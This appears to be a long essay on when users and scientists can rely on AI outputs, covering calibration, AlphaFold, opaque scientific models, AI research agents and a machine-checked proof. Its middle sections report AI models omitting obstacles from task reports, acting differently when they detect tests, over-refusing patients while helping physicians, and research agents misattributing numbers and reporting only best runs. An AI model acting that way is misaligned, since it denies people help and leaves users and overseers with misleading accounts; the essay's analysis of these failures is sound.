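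The third condition has the least obvious connection to reliance. In one experiment, researchers gave application-ranking models the same résumés under different names, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons by race. A recruiter who relies on such a ranking has worse evidence than she thinks, so here the injustice also causes error. But the same system might correctly report which university a candidate attended. The unfair ranking would be a reason to object to the system, but not to doubt that answer.

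Humility isn't always necessary either, because some answers are easy to check however confidently the system gives them. The conditions are more plausible as a list of what users need when they can't easily check an answer themselves, as lawyers and patients often can't. The framework also doesn't specify how much humility or access is enough for a given use, so a hospital or court would have to decide that before applying it.

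### How well do language models signal their limits?

A model's accuracy on ordinary tests is a poor guide to whether it recognises questions it can't answer. MetaMedQA, a 2025 benchmark that the framework cites, tests whether models notice when none of the available answers to a medical question is correct, and whether they can judge what they don't know. Models that did well on standard medical tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Ordinary exams reward a model for always choosing the best available option, which is a mistake when every option is wrong. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between the two skills.

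A system can also signal doubt by declining to answer. AVA-AI, a research tool used by more than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries, originally searched about 50 reports and declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions. Users took the refusals to mean the tool wasn't very capable. After its collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10% of questions, and users could more easily read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

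The early users were partly right, since a tool with 50 reports can't answer most questions. The refusal rates also don't show whether AVA-AI declined the questions it would have got wrong. A tool that refuses 100 questions in 1,000 wastes people's time if it would have got most of them right.

Refusals can also mislead users about what a model knows. IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark, tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios, with ten responses to each. In 22 of the scenarios, researchers presented the same facts both as a patient's question and as a physician's. Across the five models in this comparison, the physician's version drew more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received only a suggestion to see a professional. The patient might reasonably have concluded that the model didn't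 know the answer.

The benchmark also showed that an AI judge can miss such failures. The judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. A developer who used that judge to test whether its models were suitably cautious would have mistaken many unhelpful refusals for good ones.

### Obstacles left out of a report

Users increasingly give AI models whole tasks and then read a report of what the model did. A missing warning matters more here, because the user may not have seen any of the work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that two models OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, more often failed in two tests to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, covers this in a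 section called "Blocker Deception".

Suppose a user asks a model to add up a company's expenses from 12 monthly files, and the file for March is missing. The model might add up the other 11 and report a total. Each monthly figure could be correct, but the total would be too low, and the spreadsheet could look as polished as a complete one. The model could warn the user not to rely on the total by adding one sentence about the missing file.

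*From Process to Evidence* explains why a careful reader may miss an omission in a generated legal document. A lawyer can look up an invented citation because it appears in the text. But if the document leaves out a decision that the court has to follow, nothing in the text points to the gap, and she can find it only by repeating the research. The paper adds that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample. That claim is too strong, since someone could have a model draft 200 briefs of the same kind and count how many leave out an important decision. The paper itself calls for error rates on legal tasks. The count wouldn't show what is missing from the next brief, but it would help the lawyer estimate how likely that brief is to omit an important decision.

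The new models performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as their developers intend, according to the system card's summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that reduce the omissions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is still investigating the causes. Some omissions remain, and people who use the models outside Codex may not benefit from its instructions.

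OpenAI had already withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the same kind of problem. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short in how it communicated its work to users and in staying within what they had authorised. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within those limits and persisting when a task gets difficult. Stopping at every missing file would make a model tiresome to use, but it can at least tell users when it has worked around one.

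### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out how they should behave. Its ethical aims include high standards of honesty, and ethics generally comes before helpfulness when the two conflict, so Claude should not sound surer than the evidence allows just to make an answer more satisfying. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital using a specialised model would have to check which of the standards apply.

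OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which includes principles for how models should behave with teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the resulting rules. The model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With users under 18, it should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage those who seem to need support to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people.

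This kind of dependence can harm users even when the answers are right. A lonely teenager could get sensible advice from a chatbot every evening and still be worse off if she stopped talking to her friends. A well-calibrated confidence score wouldn't protect her, because it would only show how likely each answer was to be right.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which isn't evidence that the models do it. Checking whether Claude is honest about uncertainty would require collecting answers it gave with different degrees of confidence and counting how many are right at each level. OpenAI does report some results for its own rules. GPT-6 Astra scored better than an earlier model on emotional reliance among users under 18. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

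OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it detects a test, the results will overstate how carefully it does so in ordinary use.

### Confidence in a poem or a design

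A chatbot could label a wedding poem it wrote "90%", but it is not clear what would have to happen nine times out of ten for the label to be accurate, because there is no rate at which poems are right. Dorsch and Deroy's proposal doesn't cover this case, since it concerns programs that developers can test against known answers.

The label could be meaningful if it were a prediction of how people will react. "There is a 90% chance that the couple will like this poem" is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 couples who receive poems with that label like them, although some would say they did out of politeness. A designer could similarly test a prediction that most customers will prefer one package to another. People can like a dull poem because it is about them, so neither prediction measures how good the work is.

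The writer also needs less help judging a poem's quality than a nurse needs checking a dose, because the writer can read the whole poem and decide whether she likes it. But she may not be able to tell that a line was copied from a published poet, and a designer may not know that a logo resembles a trademark. A warning about either would be useful.

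## When are the conditions met in the empirical sciences?

Protein structure prediction is probably the best case for relying on AI in science. People could not do the work at the scale biologists wanted, and independent scientists tested the leading program, AlphaFold, on proteins whose shapes its makers had not seen. Researchers can also test a program's confidence in a predicted structure against measurements, which nobody can do for a chatbot's confidence in a poem.

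### AlphaFold and the protein-structure problem

Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence from its gene, but they know no general rule for working out its folded shape from that sequence, so laboratories have had to measure shapes one at a time. According to Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2024), the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them measured in laboratories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million.

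If laboratories measured 15,000 protein structures a year, measuring 200 million would take over 13,000 years. Many of these proteins resemble one another, so biologists wouldn't need to measure them all, but even 1% would take more than a century. People are inadequate here only because they are too slow. When a laboratory succeeds in measuring a protein, the structure it gets is usually more accurate than AlphaFold's, and AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements.

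The evidence that AI predictions of protein structure are trustworthy comes mainly from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not published, and give the competing teams only the sequences, so the teams can't adjust their programs to fit the answers. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

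CASP's main score is the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result, since two measurements of the same protein also differ slightly.

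AlphaFold2, the version DeepMind entered in 2020, had a median score of 92.4. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms. The structural biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, his account of the competition, that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. He agreed, even though he thought the program had made parts of his own field's research obsolete, which makes his agreement more persuasive than a company's announcement.

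CASP tested AlphaFold2 on fewer than 100 proteins, all with structures that laboratories had managed to measure. Structures that are hard to measure may also be hard to predict.

### Confidence scores and known failures

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely its predicted distances from its neighbours would match those in a measured structure. DeepMind advises users to treat predictions that score above 90 as highly accurate and not to interpret the shape where scores are below 50. A very low score often means that the corresponding part of the protein has no fixed shape.

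Because pLDDT estimates how accurately each residue is placed relative to its neighbours, it can be high throughout a protein whose two halves are wrongly placed relative to each other. AlphaFold has another score, the predicted aligned error, for this kind of mistake. *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction* (Agarwal and McShan) explains how to use both scores and discusses the program's weaknesses with proteins that are not compact and rigid.

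High confidence scores are useful evidence but not a guarantee. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data from about 100 protein crystals. The typical difference between a prediction and the measured structure was 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between measurements of the same protein in different crystals. About 10% of the most confident predictions had substantial errors. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

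An error of one ångström hardly matters to a biologist who wants to know which part of a protein faces outwards, but it can matter a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket. AlphaFold2 also leaves out other molecules that may be attached to the protein and change its shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include some of them.

Some proteins switch between two folds. When Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold2 on such proteins in 2022, 94% of its predictions matched one of the measured folds but not the other. AlphaFold2's confidence was moderate or high for most of the amino acids that changed position. A biologist who saw only the prediction would have no warning that a second fold existed.

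Researchers seem to disagree about how much checking AlphaFold's predictions need. Zakharova says most scientists who use it take its structures at face value. But the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI, cites a survey in which only 6% of structural biologists said they "usually or always trust the results", and adds that laboratories are publishing more measured structures than before. The two claims may be about different people. A structural biologist has the equipment to check a prediction and often needs more detail than it provides, while someone in another field may need only a rough shape.

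Researchers have good reason to rely on AlphaFold's prediction for a compact protein with high confidence scores, for any purpose that can tolerate small errors. They have much less reason to rely on it alone for the details of a drug's binding site, or for a protein that changes shape.

### Are the predictions scientific knowledge?

Scientists can rely on a prediction without knowing it is true. Zakharova asks whether AlphaFold's untested predictions count as scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true.

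1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

If AlphaFold has learned a principle of protein folding, nobody can extract it from the network. Claim 3 then implies that the principle isn't scientific knowledge, and claim 2 implies that the predictions aren't either. This contradicts claim 1.

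Zakharova gives up claim 3. She defends claim 1 by pointing out that scientists use predicted structures the same way they use measured ones, so calling the predictions "quasi-knowledge" would make no practical difference. To defend claim 2, she imagines a guru who often correctly predicts which discoveries will win Nobel Prizes. She argues that this record wouldn't make the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge. By contrast, she says, scientists could know of black holes decades before anyone had an image of one, because black holes followed from general relativity.

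Zakharova rejects claim 3 by adapting the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. On this view, a claim can be scientific knowledge if it can be stated, if science has ways of filtering out false claims of that kind, and if people can use it in further work. A textbook in a library can contain knowledge that nobody currently has in mind. Bird thinks such knowledge serves its function mainly through people's access to it. Zakharova goes further and argues that nobody needs to be able to access it.

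The weak point in Zakharova's argument is the principle that AlphaFold is supposed to have learned. CASP filters out bad predictions, but nobody has tested the principle separately, because nobody can state it. AlphaFold might instead be using a shortcut that gives the right shapes. Zakharova acknowledges this possibility but leaves it for another investigation, although her conclusion depends on AlphaFold having learned the principle.

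She also considers a weaker version of claim 2, in which a prediction counts as knowledge if it came from enough data by a suitable method for filtering out falsehoods. She objects that this only restates that the outputs are reliable, which everyone already accepts. But reliability is what matters to a laboratory deciding whether to plan an experiment around a predicted structure. Whether the prediction counts as knowledge matters more when judging what science as a whole has achieved. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded AlphaFold's developers for predicting structures, but biologists still want to know how proteins fold.

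### Who answers for an opaque tool?

Koskinen thinks opaque AI threatens the way scientists depend on each other. Members of a large research team cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust each other to follow accepted procedures and report honestly. They also have to trust each other's judgement about risks, for example whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed discovery. Training, peer review and good records reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on people doing their jobs honestly.

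A chemist who doesn't understand an ordinary instrument, such as a spectrometer, can trust the engineers who built it, because they understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can fully answer for an essentially opaque AI system, because even its developers can't know everything that affects its outputs. She describes a small printed pattern that makes image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers could not entirely explain why it worked.

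Koskinen concludes that treating the scientist and the AI as a single extended agent doesn't restore responsibility. Some philosophers accept such an agent only if the human can monitor the tool, but the AI's opacity prevents this. The philosopher Andy Clark doesn't require monitoring, but on his view the scientist would be responsible for a process she can't oversee.

Ortmann offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Biologists don't need someone who understands what the network learned, because they can trust the researchers who tested it. In CASP these researchers are easy to identify, and they can be careless or dishonest. Trust between accountable people therefore still has a role, but biologists now place it in the instrument's testers instead of its builders.

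This is a good answer for AlphaFold, but it depends on having a test as good as CASP. Koskinen could also reply that the testers can answer only for the cases they tested. If AlphaFold is wrong about a protein unlike any in CASP, a biologist may waste a year on the wrong structure even though nobody failed to do their job.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. Koskinen assumes that taking full responsibility for a tool requires understanding everything that affects its output. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the tool so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

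He gives two examples. Parents are usually liable for damage caused by a three-year-old, although they can't follow what happens in the child's brain. Scientists are also partly opaque to themselves, as Koskinen accepts, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may not be what led them to it. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own work.

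The example of the scientist is more convincing than that of the child. A parent can pay for a window the child broke without vouching for what the child says, but a scientist needs someone to vouch for the tool's outputs. Science has developed replication, peer review and reporting rules partly to cope with minds that nobody can inspect, and developers and independent auditors can apply similar checks to AI.

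Koskinen has since denied both that developers can be responsible in this way for an opaque system's processing and that tools for explaining AI can supply the public reasons science requires. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters argues that both are possible and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable in human science too. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view gives companies an excuse when the opaque systems they built fail, because it implies that nobody can take full responsibility for them.

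### Opaque AI for discovery only

A more cautious proposal is to use opaque AI to suggest hypotheses but not to justify them. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi bases this on an old distinction between how scientists come up with an idea and how they show that it is true. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its tail. The dream was not evidence for the ring, which chemists accepted because of experiments. Mizrahi thinks scientists should treat an opaque AI's output the same way and never accept "the computer said so" as a justification.

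Duede had already described two cases in which scientists used AI like this. In one, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of knots was related to their algebra, but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a number that describes part of its algebra, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, which suggested a connection. The mathematicians then identified the three measurements that contributed most to its predictions and guessed a formula. They found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be just as valid if the formula had come from somewhere else.

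In Duede's other case, geophysicists wanted to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then test an improved theory that used these quantities, without anyone having to rely on the network's predictions.

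The network may not have been necessary. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple statistical formula with two adjustable parameters predicted the aftershocks as well as the network did. This supports Peters's point against Koskinen that scientists can often replace an opaque model with a transparent one without losing accuracy.

AlphaFold fits the proposal less well. Some scientists do use it only to generate hypotheses. Feng Ren and colleagues used a predicted structure to look for a molecule that would bind to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They found one after making only seven compounds. The laboratory test justified the claim that the molecule binds, so nobody had to rely on AlphaFold for that. But if all seven had failed, the researchers wouldn't have known whether the structure was wrong or the molecules were badly designed.

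Other scientists treat the structure itself as established. Mizrahi would have to call this a mistake, because he holds that nobody can justify an output without knowing how the system produced it. AlphaFold's record at CASP seems to refute this. If Kekulé had dreamed the structures of 100 molecules and 90 had turned out to be right, chemists would have had some reason to believe the next one. Mizrahi allows that an idea's origin can count as evidence if the idea came from an established and reliable method. Dreaming is not such a method, but AlphaFold has a much better claim to be one.

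He also argues that science depends on open methods, so that others can reproduce a result. But anyone can run AlphaFold2 on the same sequence, since DeepMind released the code, and a laboratory can check the prediction by measuring the protein. Others still can't examine the reasoning that leads from the sequence to the prediction, which is a good reason to demand stronger tests but doesn't make the tests worthless.

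### Black hole images

A discovery-only rule raises a different problem in astronomy, where an algorithm's image can itself be the finding. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes. The telescopes collect only scattered pieces of the signal, and many different images would fit the data. Algorithms select one using assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

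People are too slow at analyzing data here as well. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that the 2019 image of the black hole M87\* used data from 2017, and that an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Planned telescopes would collect far more data. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could use opaque machine learning to catch up, and propose conditions for relying on it.

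- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should track any bias that comes from the way they built the method.
- They should test the method where they already have good evidence from other sources.
- In new territory, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

Under the third condition, astronomers could use an opaque program to monitor a black hole they have already studied at the same resolution. The fourth condition would apply to sharper images or new kinds of object. Doboszewski and Elder would not accept a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning unless there was independent evidence or an argument for the method's reliability.

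A simpler case comes from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Researchers used 1,488 asteroid trails identified by volunteers to train a program, which then found 2,487 possible new trails. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. The program's unchecked output would have made a poor catalogue, but the astronomers needed only a list short enough to check.

Machine learning can also fail outside its training data in ways that an ordinary test doesn't detect. In a cosmology study from 2022, a program used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its simulated universe contained, with an error of up to 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Such a program is of little use for studying the real universe until astronomers know which set of simulations is more realistic.

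Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of simulations that don't use machine learning. None of the simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, satisfied all 11 observational tests, and astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculations are too coarse. PRIMO, an imaging method that learned from 30,720 simulated images, could pass on any faults in those simulations. It produced a picture of the black hole M87\* twice as sharp as the original, but the extra detail came partly from the simulations, so the picture can't be independent evidence that they are right.

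AlphaFold largely meets these conditions. CASP tested it against good measurements, and a laboratory can check any prediction that matters enough. Its training data meet the conditions less well, because they come mostly from proteins that laboratories could measure. In research on both proteins and black holes, opaque AI can do more than suggest ideas, as long as someone has an independent way to find out when it is wrong.

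### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks sometimes make accurate predictions from patterns that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in 2019 by training a new network on photographs altered in the same way as the panda that a network classified as a gibbon. Each photograph had a label that looked wrong to people, such as "cat" for a dog, but the new network could classify ordinary photographs much better than chance. It must have learned patterns in the altered photographs that also help to distinguish real cats from real dogs.

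In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether patterns like these are something for scientists to investigate or artefacts of the way networks process data. An artefact is a pattern that comes from the instrument rather than the thing under study, such as the flare a bright light leaves in a photograph. A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact, since people can't see X-rays either. Accuracy on a test doesn't rule out an artefact, because an artefact can help with predictions as long as the same instrument or software produced all the data. Testing the network on data from a different source can expose such an artefact. The failure in the cosmology study suggests that the program had learned something peculiar to one set of simulations.

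Researchers often use explanation tools like LIME to try to find out what a network has learned. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these explanations can't by themselves show how the world works. They distinguish the phenomenon *f*, a model *h* that predicts it, and an explanation *g* of the model. Reliability tests compare *h*'s predictions with what happens in *f*, and faithfulness tests compare *g* with *h*. Neither compares how the model reaches its predictions with how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

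Oh and Jin think that even if a model were perfectly reliable and its explanation perfectly faithful, there would still be a gap between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon. A quartz watch and a pendulum clock can agree to the second, but a complete and accurate account of the watch would teach a reader nothing about pendulums. An explanation of a model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but scientists need theory, experiments or other evidence to show that it does work that way.

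Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, are more optimistic. Philosophers have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. Rowbottom and colleagues extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2. The best explanation for the success of these systems may be that they accurately represent critical aspects of the world.

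Both views could be right about AlphaFold. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. It may therefore correctly represent which parts of a protein touch. But those related sequences play no part in how a real protein folds, so even a perfect account of how AlphaFold uses them would not explain folding. Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, whom Mizrahi quotes, compare using AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film and learning how it ends but not why.

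### AI research agents

AlphaFold does one kind of task, and scientists can measure the right answer. AI research agents are language models that choose a question, run experiments and write a paper about the results. A reader who relies on the paper relies on all of these steps, but usually sees only the paper.

In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge examined the 135 papers and the files behind them. Only 21 passed its check for research integrity, which included whether the numbers in the paper matched the recorded results, and none passed all the later checks of completeness and scientific quality. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures more closely.

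They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a setting, not a result. A reviewer who only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

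Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number with the description of each result. Human reviewers could trace 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the others were also traceable. A reader can use it to find numbers that need no further checking, but the rest aren't necessarily false.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it might have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers. It ranked the groups of companies in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking seems more reliable than the pass rate.

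A paper can report its numbers correctly and still have little scientific value. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents questions from two unpublished studies. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the researchers who ran the original studies rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they do show that good code is weak evidence of a good result.

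An agent can also overstate a result by running nearly the same experiment many times and reporting only the best run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did this and barely disclosed it. Little of the improvement the agents claimed remained once the evaluator corrected for this selection. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the true level, so an agent can report a real score from the right experiment and still claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

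Neither condition is well supported for this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues used studies that people had already carried out, so people were capable of that task, and a reader can't assume that an agent's account of its work is accurate. An agent's result can still be worth having if someone can check it easily. For example, running a program is enough to verify that it is faster, but checking a claim about why one material conducts better than another may require repeating most of the experiments.

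### How researchers limit their reliance

Scientists have developed their own ways of coping with language models. In Gautam and Choi's (2026) study, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, 15 researchers thought aloud while using AI to find papers, summarise them and develop research questions. Most were doctoral students, in fields from astrophysics to labour history.

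Ten of the 15 participants limited AI to supporting tasks such as organising papers and taking notes, and nine insisted on making the central scholarly judgements themselves. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. Some wrote longer and more restrictive prompts, though three said this took extra time and effort. A neuroscientist pointed out that a citation could be real and still have no connection to the question, so checking that a paper exists isn't enough.

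These habits make sense for people who can't measure how reliable a tool is on their own questions. Keeping AI to minor tasks limits the harm a mistake can do, though a task can seem minor when it isn't. If an AI tool leaves the most important paper out of a reading list, the researcher may miss that someone has already answered her question, even if she makes every later judgement carefully.

All 15 researchers also judged papers partly by signs of credibility, such as whether they knew the authors, how often others had cited the work and where it had appeared. These signs can help a researcher choose what to read, though they put good work by unknown authors at a disadvantage. They don't show whether the AI has summarised a paper correctly, and a respected name may make her less likely to check.

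## Is a checked proof enough if no one understands it?

Checking an AI agent's scientific paper can mean repeating its experiments, but a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, whether a person or an AI wrote it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a model from his employer, Anthropic. Several programs have checked every step, but no person has read the whole proof, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it.

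Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how far the prime numbers differ from their expected distribution. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, but there are 78,498. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any x of at least 2,657 is less than √x ln(x)/(8π), which is about 550 when x is a million. Alpöge's proof means this bound holds without assuming the hypothesis. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same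 claim about a larger family of functions.

### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones. If such a polynomial has a zero repeated 20 times at every point he wanted to count, there can be at most 50 points. Mathematicians can test for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

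thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the letter in which Alpöge described how they got around this. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the setting in the full problem where they might work again. There the proof replaces differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, it needs about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. By the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude had "far outpaced" him.

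The work took from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A machine-written English version came to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had described those parts from a machine-written summary, and warned that his description "might make zero sense". He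 intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

### What a proof checker does

Lean has two main parts. The elaborator, a large program, translates what the author wrote, shortcuts included, into a proof with every step spelled out. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks each step against fixed rules. If a step concludes B from A and "A implies B", the kernel confirms that the proof has already established both and that A is exactly the same in each. The check doesn't depend on what A means or who wrote the proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

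Every proof starts from axioms. Lean has three standard ones: the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely, and two rules about when statements or objects count as equal. An author can add more, and if she adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it.

So the kernel's acceptance alone doesn't settle the matter. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered them for Alpöge's proof the day after the proof's release. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

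1. Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean? Several checkers, including ones by outside programmers in other languages, accepted it.

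Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Some Lean proofs also use other axioms. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further functions, using three extra axioms that stand for published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches its theorem, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* points out.

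People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Suppose someone defined the zeta function only by the sum at the start of this section, and stated that wherever the sum converges, every zero has a real part of 1/2. The kernel would accept a short proof of this true statement, because the function has no zeros there, but the proof wouldn't help settle the Riemann hypothesis.

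*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis the year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician who wants to know what Alpöge and Claude proved needs to read that line and the definitions behind it, but she can skip the 17 million lines of proof.

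### Claude's mistakes and the checkers' mistakes

Claude can produce an invalid proof as fluently as a valid one. This matters much less when a good checker tests the proof before it reaches the reader. Suppose an AI writes a million proofs, of which only 1,000 are valid, and a checker accepts every valid proof and one in a million invalid ones. It will accept about 1,001 proofs, and 99.9% of those will be valid, even though 99.9% of the proofs the AI wrote were invalid. A proof that passes also seems to meet Pritchard's safety condition, since the checker would very probably have rejected it if Claude had made a mistake.

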